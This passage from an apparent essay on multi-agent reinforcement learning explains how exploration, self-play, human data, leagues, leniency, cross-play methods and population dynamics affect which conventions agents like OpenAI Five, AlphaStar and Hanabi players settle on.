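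Playing against past versions was meant to avoid what OpenAI calls strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its latest opponent but loses the ability to deal with others. Past versions help preserve strategies the agent has already used, but they do little to help it find one that no version has played.

Giving the agents a new choice could even make them worse. In Dota 2, a player can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, an option called buyback. At first a script decided when to use it. When the developers handed the decision to the network all at once, the network made worse choices than the script. The agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback, and their strength dropped significantly. Berner and colleagues thought the agents would probably have recovered, but perhaps only by repeating much of their training. The developers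 instead introduced such changes in a small share of games and slowly raised that share to 100 per cent.

An item called Divine Rapier caused a similar problem in a second training run, which the developers named Rerun. They started it from random weights with all the final heroes and items already in place. When the agents began using the Rapier, their rewards and skill declined, and banning the item let them improve again. The original run did not have this problem. Its agents got the Rapier only after they had learned to value their teammates' rewards as much as their own, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this order explains the difference. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up, so the item may make individual rewards much more variable.

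Rerun is also a rare comparison of a long training history with a fresh start. It took two months, against ten for the original run, and used about a fifth of the computation. Yet it won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final version of the original, which had levelled off at a lower strength. Something in the original agent's history held it back, even though it kept exploring throughout training.

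That something need not have been an arbitrary early habit. During the original run, the developers changed the game or the network more than twenty times and tried many training settings, some of which they later reversed. Rerun used the final game version, network and settings from the start. A cleaner test would repeat Rerun several times with different seeds and look for strategies that differ between runs. OpenAI's two completed runs show one small sign of agreement. When versions of Rerun analysed a match that the original had played, their predictions of who would win converged on the original's.

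### AlphaStar's human games

DeepMind used human strategies instead of varying the game when it trained AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The imitating agent could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next.

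Reinforcement learning started from this imitating agent, and human games continued to influence training. AlphaStar was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating agent. Its network also often received a summary of the strategy from a randomly chosen human game, called the statistic *z*. This listed the first 20 units and buildings the player built, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. AlphaStar could earn extra reward for following that strategy.

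If *z* describes an early air attack, AlphaStar tries an air attack for the whole game, just as a Dota agent plays a whole game with the hero it receives. It also starts with some skill at flying the aircraft, because it has imitated people who did so. The human games therefore lead AlphaStar to try the strategy and make the result a fairer test of it.

The researchers tested these components in a simplified setting, with one map and both players using Protoss, one of the game's three races. They measured strength in Elo, setting the score of a program that never acts at zero.

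| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and the strategy statistic | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the game's own "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. Starting from human play and then training freely scored only 84 points more than imitation alone, while adding the penalty raised the score by another 380. Human games were therefore probably useful as more than a head start. Without the penalty, the agent seems to have lost useful parts of what it had learned from people before it could improve on them.

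These runs lasted 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at the speed of the full training run. DeepMind trained the final agents for 44 days, so the agent without human data may not have had enough time. The experiment shows that undirected exploration was far too slow at this scale, but not what the agent would have learned with longer training.

The researchers limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute to make matches with people fairer. In another experiment, raising this limit made the trained agent slightly weaker, possibly because it focused more on controlling units precisely and less on learning varied strategies.

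AlphaStar may also pick up new habits from the human data. If good players had all overlooked a strategy, no value of *z* would describe it, and the penalty would discourage AlphaStar from trying it. The method replaces the learner's arbitrary early choices with ones that people have tested against one another for years, which are probably better but not certain to be right. AlphaStar could still depart from human opinion. Irpan mentions its success with a unit called the Stalker, though he adds that this seemed to require very precise control.

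### A league that looks for weaknesses

Human data provided strategies to try, but AlphaStar also needed opponents that would exploit its mistakes. DeepMind trained twelve agents at the same time, in what it called a league, and regularly saved frozen copies of them. By the end the league had almost 900 players.

Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against saved players, favouring the ones they found hardest to beat. The researchers weighted each opponent by (1 − *x*) raised to some power, where *x* is the main agent's chance of winning. If the power is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times in ten. The main agents therefore keep facing a rare but effective counter-strategy even when hundreds of other opponents are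 easy to beat.

The other nine agents were exploiters. Three of them trained only against the main agents, and six looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general if it could beat its targets. DeepMind reset the exploiters to the imitating agent from time to time so that they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining old attacks.

An exploiter does much the same job as the adversary that beat KataGo, but AlphaStar played against its exploiters throughout training and could adapt to them.

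In the simplified setting, a league of main agents alone produced an agent with 1,540 Elo. Adding the exploiters that targeted the main agents raised this to 1,693, and adding the league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, with each using its best mixture of players. This comparison reflects how hard a league is to exploit, and the three leagues scored 6, 35 and 62 per cent, in the same order. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since every exploiter needs its own training system.

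An agent trained by ordinary self-play, against current opponents only, reached 1,519 Elo, just 21 points below one that also faced past players. But it kept forgetting how to beat strategies it had once mastered. Its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the agent that also faced past players.

The full league's main agents also improved against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies, including early flying units. Their online games against people were a weaker test of robustness, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't measure how well it would hold up if the same opponents played it repeatedly and searched for a weakness.

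### Long games without human examples

OpenAI Five learned without any human games, so long games don't always require them. But OpenAI supplied human knowledge in other ways. Scripts controlled what the heroes bought and the order in which they learned their abilities. AlphaStar had to make comparable decisions itself, with human games as a guide. OpenAI's developers also used their own experience of Dota to choose rewards that OpenAI Five received during the game, for things such as collecting gold and killing enemies.

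When OpenAI trained the one-against-one bot on wins and losses alone, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off partway. Frequent rewards thus made exploration much easier, but the bot still reached a semi-professional standard without them.

Such rewards can also hide an improvement. While investigating a fault, an OpenAI developer set 128 of the network's learned values to zero, and the altered agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this change because it hardly affected the hand-made reward.

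Winter (2021), in *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by self-play from random weights in CodeCraft, a smaller strategy game about building and steering drones. Six times a second, the agent chooses an action for each drone from a short list that includes moving forward, turning and building particular types of drone, whereas AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A random action is much more likely to be meaningful in CodeCraft, so success there is only weak evidence that an agent could learn StarCraft II the same way.

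The best example of an agent learning a skill through longer training comes from Dota 2. In a technique called creep blocking, a player walks in front of their own computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. OpenAI had taught this to its one-against-one bot with a special reward. Later a developer went on holiday and left an agent training for games of two against two, to see how much it would improve with more training. When he came back, it had learned to block without any special reward. Blocking takes many coordinated actions, but even a brief block may slow the soldiers a little, so an agent can probably learn it gradually. In StarCraft II, by contrast, a player must spend resources on a fleet of aircraft long before it wins a fight.

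## Cooperative games: when a partner's random moves hide the better option

Players in a cooperative game share one score, and a good option may score well only if both choose it, as on the resurfaced road in the first section. When one player tries such an option at random, the result depends on what the partner does in the same round. If the partner is also choosing at random, the trial will usually make the option look bad.

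### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies pairs of learners that choose at the same time and receive the same reward. In its "climbing game", each player has three options, here called A, B and C. The table shows the reward both players get.

| | Column player: A | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
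| **Row player: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row player: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pair does best if both play A, but both lose 30 points if one plays A and the other plays B. Both playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B. Both playing C is not, because the row player can raise the score from 5 to 6 by switching to B alone.

In the simplest version, each player ignores its partner and keeps a running average Q of the reward from each of its own options. After a round with reward r, it updates the option it used:

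Q ← Q + λ(r − Q)

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far one result moves the average. Claus and Boutilier call such a player an independent learner.

At the start both players choose at random, and their averages approach these values:

| Option | Row player's average | Column player's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| B | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.7 |

C looks best to both players, even though they have already tried the best combination, A with A, many times. Random play produces it in one round out of nine. They scored 11 each time, but equally frequent scores of −30 outweighed this in A's average.

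The learners then choose A less often. Claus and Boutilier used Boltzmann exploration, a common rule that gives each option a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T falls during training, which makes choices less random. With the averages in the table and a temperature of 5, the row player would choose A 14 per cent of the time and the column player 11 per cent, so both would choose A in only 1.5 per cent of rounds.

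### From C to B, but not to A

Random choice helps the pair leave C. Suppose each player picks one of the three options at random on a fraction ε of rounds, called its error rate, and follows its habit on the rest. The row player will sometimes try B while its partner plays C, and score 6 instead of 5. If the column player's error rate is below 12 per cent, B has a higher average score than C, so the row player switches to B. Against B, the column player scores 7 with B and 6 with C, so it switches too if the row player's error rate is below about 8 per cent.

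So far this is what the optimist predicts. The pair drops an early consensus on C because each step pays for the player who takes it. The step from B to A is different. If the column player habitually plays B, the row player's averages are:

A: −30 + 23.7ε

B: 7 − 12.7ε

For the row player, A overtakes B only if the error rate ε exceeds 102 per cent, which is impossible. For the column player, the threshold is about 96.5 per cent, but at that rate C would look better than either A or B. If the partner plays only A and B, A becomes a player's best choice once the partner plays A about three-quarters of the time.

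At an error rate of 5 per cent, a player who usually chooses B tries A once in 60 rounds. Of every 60 trials, 58 score −30, one scores 0 and one scores 11. The two players try A together about once in 3,600 rounds. At an error rate of 10 per cent, they do so about once in 900 rounds, but the column player then does slightly better by returning to C, which avoids the penalty when its partner randomly plays A. More errors therefore lead to more joint trials of A and make B less attractive, but they do not make A the better choice for either player.

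Claus and Boutilier used a second game to show that the size of the penalty matters. Both players score 10 if they both choose A or both choose C, and 2 if they both choose B. If one chooses A and the other C, they receive a penalty k, and every other combination scores 0. Against a random partner, A averages (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B looks better once the penalty is worse than −8. With a penalty of −100, A averages −30, and Claus and Boutilier consider it virtually certain that the pair will settle on B. With smaller penalties, A or C sometimes averages high enough early on by chance, and the pair then reaches one of the better equilibria. In their experiments, pairs reached these equilibria less often as the penalty grew.

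### Learning from one success in 900

A single score of 11 barely changes the estimate of a learner that averages its rewards. Claus and Boutilier compared this learner with a joint-action learner, which sees what its partner did and stores a separate value for each of the nine combinations of actions. After both players choose A once, the joint-action learner has recorded that this combination gives a reward of 11.

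That knowledge alone doesn't change a joint-action learner's choice. The learner rates each option by weighting the value of each combination by how often the partner has made its part of that combination. If the partner nearly always plays B, A still has an expected value close to −30. In a plain coordination game, where matching choices scored 10 and all others 0, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners did only a little better than independent ones.

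The stored value becomes useful if the learner explores optimistically. Claus and Boutilier proposed exploration rules that favour an option for what it could earn with a cooperative partner, and report that such rules make the best equilibrium more likely. In the climbing game, both players would see the same successful trial. If both then favoured A for its possible 11 points, they would choose it together again much more often than two players making independent errors, and their beliefs about each other would begin to favour switching to A.

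Lenient learning works even if the players can't see each other's actions. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) propose that a learner should ignore many of its low rewards early in training, because a partner's exploration may have caused them, and fewer as training goes on.

Suppose a lenient learner in the climbing game tries each option ten times against a random partner and keeps only the best reward. Each trial of A has a one in three chance of scoring 11, so there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the ten does. The best reward for B will almost always be 7, and for C it will be 5 or 6. The learner ranks the options correctly, using the same trials that misled the averaging learner.

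Panait and colleagues tested this in a game with 1,024 actions per player and a reward surface with two peaks. The higher peak reached 1,050 points but was narrow, so small departures by either player sharply reduced the reward. The lower peak reached 950 and was broad. Each player had a population of 32 candidate actions. An evolutionary algorithm tested each candidate with one or more of the partner's actions, scored it by the best joint reward, and bred new candidates from the more successful ones.

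| Partner actions per test | Average final reward over 250 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 960 |
| 5 | 1,031 |
| 10 | 1,042 |
| 10 for the first five rounds of testing, then 2 | 1,047 |

If every run ended near the top of one of the peaks, these averages mean that about 10% of runs found the higher peak with a single partner action, and about 97% did with the lenient schedule. Every setting used the same number of reward evaluations, 17,600, so the gain came from using them differently.

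Leniency is most effective before a convention has formed. Once the partner plays B with 5 per cent errors, ten trials of A have only about a 15 per cent chance of including a reward of 11, and most of the others lose 30 points. Leniency is also based on the assumption that the partner's action caused the low reward. If the game itself is random, a learner that remembers only its best results will overrate a risky action that occasionally gives a high reward.

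### An easy convention and a more rewarding one

The better convention in the climbing game is risky to try alone. A better convention can also lose to a worse one simply because random players rarely complete it. Sarkar and colleagues built a game called Blind Bandits to show this.

Two players each make *k* moves, left or right, without seeing the other's moves. They receive an easy prize, S, if player one's first move and player two's last move are both left, regardless of their other moves. They receive a larger prize, G, only if player one starts with right, player two ends with right and every other move is left. Any other combination of moves scores zero.

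Random players win the easy prize, S, in one game in four and the larger prize, G, in one game in 2^(2k), which is one in 64 when each player makes k = 3 moves. With three moves each, player one therefore earns S/2 on average after starting left and G/32 after starting right, so starting left looks better unless G is more than 16 times S. As player one starts left more often, player two learns to finish left, and the sequence that wins G becomes even rarer.

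Standard self-play usually settles on the easy convention. Sarkar and colleagues also tried rewarding two agents for behaving differently, but both almost always ended up with the easy prize. With three moves each, 16 sequences win the easy prize and only one wins the larger prize. Two agents can differ on moves that don't matter and still follow the same convention.

Their own method, CoMeDi, measures difference by cross-play, which means pairing agents from separate training runs. It trains one agent by ordinary self-play. It then trains another and, in this game, subtracts the score that the new agent gets with the old one:

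training score = score with its own copy − score with the earlier agent

Suppose the earlier agent follows the easy convention. A new agent that does the same earns S with its copy and S with the earlier agent, so its training score is zero. A new agent that follows the rewarding convention earns G with its copy and nothing with the earlier agent, so its training score is G. Sarkar and colleagues ran this experiment ten times from different starting points, and the new agent consistently learned the rewarding convention.

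CoMeDi cancels the reward for the existing habit instead of adding random moves, so frequent smaller successes no longer outweigh a rare larger one. Random play still has to produce the first larger success. With ten moves each, the rewarding sequence would come up about once in a million games, so the new agent might never see it.

In the climbing game, the same subtraction would favour A from the start. Suppose the earlier agent plays B and the new agent's copy still chooses at random. Playing A earns −6.3 with the copy and −30 with the earlier agent, so its training score is about 23.7, far above that of B or C. That score is high only because A does so badly with the earlier agent, and a method that rewards such failures can encourage sabotage.

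Sarkar and colleagues found that their agents learned "handshakes", early moves that identify the partner, and then deliberately played badly with anyone who didn't respond correctly. In a game where two players try to land on the same spot on a line, agents stepped off the line in 16 per cent of cross-play games, ending the game with a large penalty. To prevent this, the researchers started some practice games from situations that a mixture of old and new partners had produced, and rewarded the agents for cooperating from there. With a suitable weight on these games, the agents stopped stepping off the line and scored the maximum when playing with copies of themselves.

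Results in the cooking game Overcooked suggest that looking for different conventions sometimes leads to better ones. In three of five kitchens, an agent that had learned from eight CoMeDi conventions served more dishes when paired with a copy of itself than an ordinary self-play agent did. In one of these kitchens, it averaged 5.36 dishes and the self-play agent averaged 3.47. Ordinary self-play did better in the other two kitchens, with 5.72 dishes to 3.83 in one of them.

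The CoMeDi agent also worked better with people than the self-play agent did. In the kitchen where it averaged 5.36 dishes with a copy of itself, 25 paid participants averaged 3.68 with it and 2.08 with the self-play agent. A separate group of eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner.

### Hanabi and conventions that outsiders can't read

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of each colour in ascending order, and they can give a limited number of hints that tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Players can convey more information by giving these hints extra meanings. In one training run, a hint about red cards might come to mean "play your newest card", while in another it might mean "discard your oldest".

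Agents from the two runs can score very well with their own copies but badly with each other, because each misreads the other's hints. Neither run's code for hints has to be worse. The two may differ only by chance, like the two replies to the Ruy Lopez in AlphaZero's training runs.

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) studies agents that face the same choice as the two drivers on the narrow road. Each agent picks the side its partner has picked more often, so once both happen to pick the same side, they keep picking it.

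In a harder version, an agent's action sometimes fails and sends it the wrong way, and its partner sees only where it ended up. A run of bad luck can then break up a convention that was working. Boutilier treats this as a fault and proposes that agents stop reconsidering once they recognise a shared convention. This saves effort, but it would protect a bad convention just as well as a good one.

Researchers have developed two methods to keep arbitrary codes out of Hanabi, and each removes a different kind of arbitrary choice. Other-Play removes choices between options that are interchangeable under the rules. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes it as a search for policies that stay the same under the symmetries of a task. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so if training renames them at random for one partner, a code that gives red a special meaning stops working,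 but one that depends on card numbers can survive.

In a game with ten doors, two players score only if they choose the same door. Nine identical doors pay 10 points each, and a distinct-looking tenth pays 9. A self-play run will probably settle on one of the identical doors. Its agent then scores 10 with a copy of itself but only about 1.1 on average with an agent from another run that also settled on an identical door. Other-Play prevents partners from coordinating on a particular one of the identical doors, so agents from both runs choose the tenth door and score 9 with any partner trained this way.

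According to Sriraman and colleagues, Off-Belief Learning suppresses arbitrary conventions that give an action a private meaning, such as secret handshakes that reveal what a player has seen. In its basic form, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. From a hint about red cards, the agent then learns only that those cards are red. At later levels of training, the agent assumes a partner from the level below, so new meanings have to build on earlier ones.

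Both methods aim to make separate runs compatible, which is a different goal from finding the best convention. In the climbing game, Other-Play would change nothing because no two options are interchangeable. In Blind Bandits, Off-Belief Learning would choose the easy convention every time, as Sarkar and colleagues point out, because that is the best response to a random partner. Its later levels would keep the easy convention, since each assumes a partner that already follows it. Perfect agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that exploration found the better option, because all the runs may have started with the same bias.

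### Learning an existing convention from a few examples

An agent that joins an established group may need to learn that group's convention even if another would be just as good. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten agents to drive to their destinations on a small grid. Different training runs produced two incompatible conventions about which side of the road to use. The agents did well with partners from their own run and worse with partners who followed the other convention.

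The researchers then gave the learners a few observations from the group they were going to join. During training, the learners received the usual reward plus a bonus for choosing the actions in those observations. This made self-play much more likely to reach the group's convention, even though there were too few examples to learn a good policy by imitation alone.

In a hunting game where cooperating is risky, the method also reached conventions that self-play alone hardly ever found. The examples moved several players towards the same convention at once, which independent errors in the climbing game can't do. A player who followed the convention was therefore more likely to meet a partner who did too.

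Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a limited version of this for a simpler learning method, in which players take turns switching to the best reply. They assume that the more closely one player follows a convention, the more reason the other has to follow it, and that learning always converges. Under these assumptions, starting the players with observed actions never makes them less likely to reach the observed convention, and with the right examples it makes them more likely to do so.

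Committing only one player to a choice does not guarantee that the others will follow. In an example from the same researchers, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that made the same choice. If one agent always plays A, the other four can still settle on B. Each of the four then earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching to A.

### Signalling a better convention

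A player may still lead a partner to a better convention by repeating the better move instead of trying it once at random. On the resurfaced road from the first section, two drivers score 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left and 0 if they collide. Suppose they pass each other 20 times, and one driver keeps right for four trips while the other is still on the left, then goes back to the left if the other hasn't switched.

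If the other driver never adapts, the pair finishes with 16 points instead of 20. If the other driver switches after the fourth trip, they earn 2 points on each of the remaining 16 trips, for a total of 32. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the other driver will adapt is above one in four. Four random trips spread over a long period would lose just as many points, but would give the other driver little reason to change.

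ConventionPlay trains agents to make such attempts. Sriraman and colleagues first use self-play to produce partners that each follow one fixed convention. They then train adaptable partners that can each follow some, but not all, of these conventions. The final agent trains with both kinds, so it has to find out which conventions its current partner can follow.

In one test, two players tried to choose matching actions over 20 rounds. The researchers paired each agent with a partner that would follow only the least valuable convention. Most agents trained by other methods adopted it after one to three rounds, whereas the ConventionPlay agent tried other actions for three to six rounds first.

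In an earlier workshop version of the study, Sriraman and colleagues observed an agent in a game where two players have to meet at one of several landmarks. When its partner could adapt, the agent headed for the most valuable landmark and then for the second most valuable, until the partner changed course. If the partner was fixed, the agent tried this for a while and then followed the partner.

The table, from the longer version of the study, gives average scores when every convention had a different value. It compares the best of the other methods in each test with the ConventionPlay variant that identified conventions by clustering. Scores are normalised, and higher is better.

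| Game | Partner | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching actions | Adaptable | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptable | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Sharing factory work | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Sharing factory work | Adaptable | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The gap is largest in the factory game, where agents trained by other methods often waited for each other to commit to a plan. Sriraman and colleagues ran five seeds per method, and some results in this game varied widely between seeds.

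Persistent signalling can also backfire if both players do it. In the workshop version's matching game with unequal payoffs, two copies of the ConventionPlay agent scored only 60 per cent of the maximum, while two copies of an agent trained by another method scored 92 per cent. When the task was to meet at landmarks, however, two ConventionPlay agents did slightly better than pairs trained by the other methods.

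ConventionPlay also needs at least one self-play run to have found the better convention. Its fixed partners come from ordinary self-play, so if every run settles on the easy prize in Blind Bandits, the final agent has nothing better to signal. Sriraman and colleagues address a milder form of this problem by giving each known convention equal weight in training, however few runs found it. In a game where self-play heavily favoured some conventions, equal weighting raised the score with a balanced set of partners by up to 40 per cent. The method can't include a convention that no run has found.

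### Why two-player zero-sum games are different

Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that if self-play converges in a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, the policy it produces is safe against any opponent, including one from another training run. As the first section mentioned, all the equilibria of such a game have the same value.

Suppose one run ends at an equilibrium where White averages a score of v, and another ends at one where White averages w. In the first run, Black plays a best reply to White's strategy and White still averages v, so White's strategy guarantees at least v against any opponent. In the second run, White plays a best reply to Black's strategy and averages only w, so Black's strategy holds any opponent to at most w. If White uses the strategy from the first run and Black uses the one from the second, White must average at least v and at most w, so v can't be greater than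 w. Pairing the other two strategies shows that w can't be greater than v.

The climbing game offers no such guarantee. A player who chooses A scores 11 if the partner also chooses A, but −30 if the partner chooses B. Equilibria can therefore have different values, here 11 and 7, and players from different equilibria can score lower together than either matched pair does.

The guarantee for zero-sum games depends on reaching an equilibrium, and KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show that even a very strong program can remain far from one. But an opponent who finds such a weakness can exploit it alone, which gives further training a mistake to correct. In the climbing game, a partner can't gain by exploiting a player who chooses B, because the two share their losses.

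With more than two players, even a game with a fixed total score can have equilibria that give the same player different scores. Two players may do well by cooperating against a third, who may do well in another equilibrium with a different alliance. Each player's result depends on which patterns of cooperation the others expect.

Diplomacy is a board game of this kind. Seven players each control a European power and reveal their moves at the same time. Armies often need support from another player's armies to advance. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained programs from scratch, without human games, to play a version with no negotiation between players. Their program was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game, self-play produced a strategy that didn't work well with the strategies of programs that had learned from human games.

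Seven copies of the strategy learned from scratch might play each other very well, so that mismatch doesn't show that the strategy was worse. But one copy among six players with different expectations is like the driver who keeps right while everyone else keeps left. The program would learn little about those expectations from random trials in self-play, because all seven players in its training games share its own expectations.

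## Populations whose members make random errors

Two partners who have settled on the lower-payoff equilibrium of the climbing game can't escape it through independent errors. A larger group sometimes can, because several members may make the same error in the same round, which gives the others a reason to follow. Two papers in the January 1993 issue of the economics journal *Econometrica* show when this happens.

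*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a group in which successful strategies spread while a few members occasionally pick something else at random. In the version presented in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), everyone plays everyone else. A player who gets a chance to change strategy picks whatever does best against the others' current choices, without trying to predict how those will change. The random choices, all called errors here, can represent slips, newcomers who don't know the convention, or deliberate exploration.

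The players in Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) know less, because each sees only a sample of recent games. In each round, a few players are drawn from a large population, and each chooses the best reply to their sample, again with occasional errors. On the resurfaced road, where passing on the right scores 2 and passing on the left scores 1, a driver who has seen five recent trips, two of them on the right, expects to score 0.8 on the right and 0.6 on the left, and so chooses the right. Two errors can therefore start a switch from left to right if the next few drivers happen to see both.

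### Two games in a group of twelve

A convention is payoff-dominant if it gives everyone a higher payoff than the alternative. The risk-dominant convention, which may be a different one, is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to follow either convention.

In the first game, A yields 4 against A and 0 against B, while B always yields 3. Everyone following A is payoff-dominant. But against a partner who flips a coin, A averages 2 and B still yields 3, so B is risk-dominant. The second game is the resurfaced road, with A for right and B for left. In that game, A is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

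Suppose twelve players all follow B in the first game. Each has eleven partners. If eight of them chose A, a player would average 32/11, or about 2.9, by choosing A, which is less than the certain 3 from B. If nine chose A, the average would be about 3.3. So nine players have to choose A by mistake before any of the others wants to join them. If all twelve follow A instead, three errors are enough to make the others want to switch, because each of the nine players still on A then has only eight partners on A and averages about 2.9, less than the 3 from B.

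In the driving example, four simultaneous errors are enough to move the population off the left, because a driver still on the left then expects a payoff of 8/11 from switching to the right and 7/11 from staying. Moving the population off the right takes eight errors. The table also shows how often enough errors would occur in the same round if each player independently made an error in 5 per cent of rounds.

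| | First game | Second game (the road) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed to leave B | 9 | 4 |
| How often they coincide | once in 2.7 billion rounds | once in 450 rounds |
| Errors needed to leave A | 3 | 8 |
| How often they coincide | once in 50 rounds | once in 62 million rounds |

Reaching the threshold makes a switch possible but not certain. The four drivers who strayed to the right each see only three others there, so they will go back if they revise first.

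Over a long enough time, the group in the first game would spend nearly all its rounds on the worse convention, and the group on the road would spend nearly all its rounds on the better one. Rarer errors increase this imbalance. If the error rate is ε, the chance of leaving A in the first game is roughly 220ε³ a round and the chance of leaving B is roughly 220ε⁹, so the group spends about 1/ε⁶ times as long on B as on A. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends on it does not approach zero as ε does. In games with two options like these, the risk-dominant convention is the only stochastically stable one if the group is large enough.

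Random errors can undo the early choice in the driving example, even though a lone driver who tries the right side still does badly. The group switches because enough drivers err at once and the others respond to the current round. If the others averaged over thousands of rounds, like the learners in the climbing game, one round with four errors would hardly change their estimates.

In the first game, random errors break up a good convention and protect a bad one, because a convention's survival depends on how safe it is to follow when others might not.

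### How long the switch takes

The number of errors needed on the road is about a third of the group's size, so it grows with the group. In the next table, the error rate stays at 5 per cent.

| Drivers | Errors needed to leave the left | How often they coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | once in 450 rounds |
| 24 | 8 | once in 72,000 rounds |
| 48 | 16 | once in 1.4 billion rounds |
| 96 | 32 | once in 350 quadrillion rounds |

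In practice, a hundred drivers would stay on the left for good, although in theory they would eventually spend nearly all their time on the right. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, concludes that for groups of even moderate size, the sensible prediction is that whichever convention came first will persist. Kandori and colleagues saw this difficulty themselves, and Weidenholzer repeats their example of the QWERTY keyboard. It is widely regarded as inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching separately are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time.

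This is an extreme case of the "enough time" problem from the first section. The optimist's conclusion holds in the driving example, but only over a period longer than any training run could last.

*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (2000) shows that a group changes faster when it can stop at steady states along the way, because the errors needed for each stage no longer have to coincide with those for the next. AlphaZero probably learned the Ruy Lopez in stages too, but there is no stable convention halfway between driving on the left and driving on the right.

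### Neighbours on a circle

Large groups can also change quickly if their members deal only with a few neighbours. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that history largely determines how a large population plays when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but that errors and adjustment may decide the outcome when each member meets only a small set of neighbours.

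Suppose the drivers are arranged in a circle and each meets only the two drivers next to them. A driver with one neighbour who keeps right and one who keeps left averages 1 by keeping right and 0.5 by keeping left. If two adjacent drivers both stray to the right, they therefore have reason to stay there, and the drivers next to them have reason to join. The group keeping right then grows at both ends until it includes every driver.

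At an error rate of 5 per cent, two adjacent drivers keep right by mistake about once in 35 rounds on a circle of 12, and about once in 5 rounds on a circle of 96, which has more places for such a pair to start. The patch of drivers keeping right takes longer to cover the bigger circle, but still dozens of rounds rather than quadrillions. Returning to the left is far harder, because the convention can spread again from any two adjacent drivers who still keep right. At least 48 of the 96 drivers would have to err at once to leave no such pair.

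But the circle speeds up whichever change the errors favour. In the first game, a player with one neighbour on each option averages 2 with A and gets 3 with B, so B spreads from a single pair, and a large population can lose its better convention within a few dozen rounds. Of the three types of model Sandholm surveys, he considers only the local one to give believable predictions without knowledge of history. It predicts the risk-dominant convention, whether or not that convention is the better one.

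Players may not have to keep making errors. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, showed that when players interact locally, revising their strategies in a random order is enough for them to coordinate on the risk-dominant strategy. But this can't help a population in which everyone already follows the other convention, because nobody has a reason to change.

A laboratory experiment with people fits the theory. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), participants repeatedly played a three-player game with one payoff-dominant and one risk-dominant equilibrium. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while participants who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. Members of fixed groups kept meeting the same partners, so they may have been able to lead one another to the better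 option, as the ConventionPlay agents try to do.

### Copying the winner, or leaving

Populations tend to settle on safe conventions because of how players respond to errors, and a different response can reverse this tendency. Weidenholzer reports Robson and Vega-Redondo's result that populations end up at the payoff-dominant convention when players meet at random and imitate whoever appears most successful.

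Suppose that in the first game all twelve players follow B, meet in random pairs each round and then copy the highest scorer. If two players try A by mistake in the same round and happen to meet, they score 4 while everyone else scores 3 or less, so the whole group moves to A. The group can leave A only after a round in which no two A players meet. That takes at least six errors, and every remaining A player must happen to be paired with a B player. Random errors therefore favour A, the better convention, in this setting.

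This resembles the lenient learning in the previous section, which also judges an option by its best results. Working out the best reply to the whole group takes more knowledge and calculation than copying, but in this game it leads to the worse convention.

Players may also do better if they can change location. In models with several locations, a player whose neighbors use a safe but inferior option can move to a place where others already use the better one, and the inferior locations empty out. According to Weidenholzer, both conventions can coexist if some players can't move.

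### When errors depend on the convention

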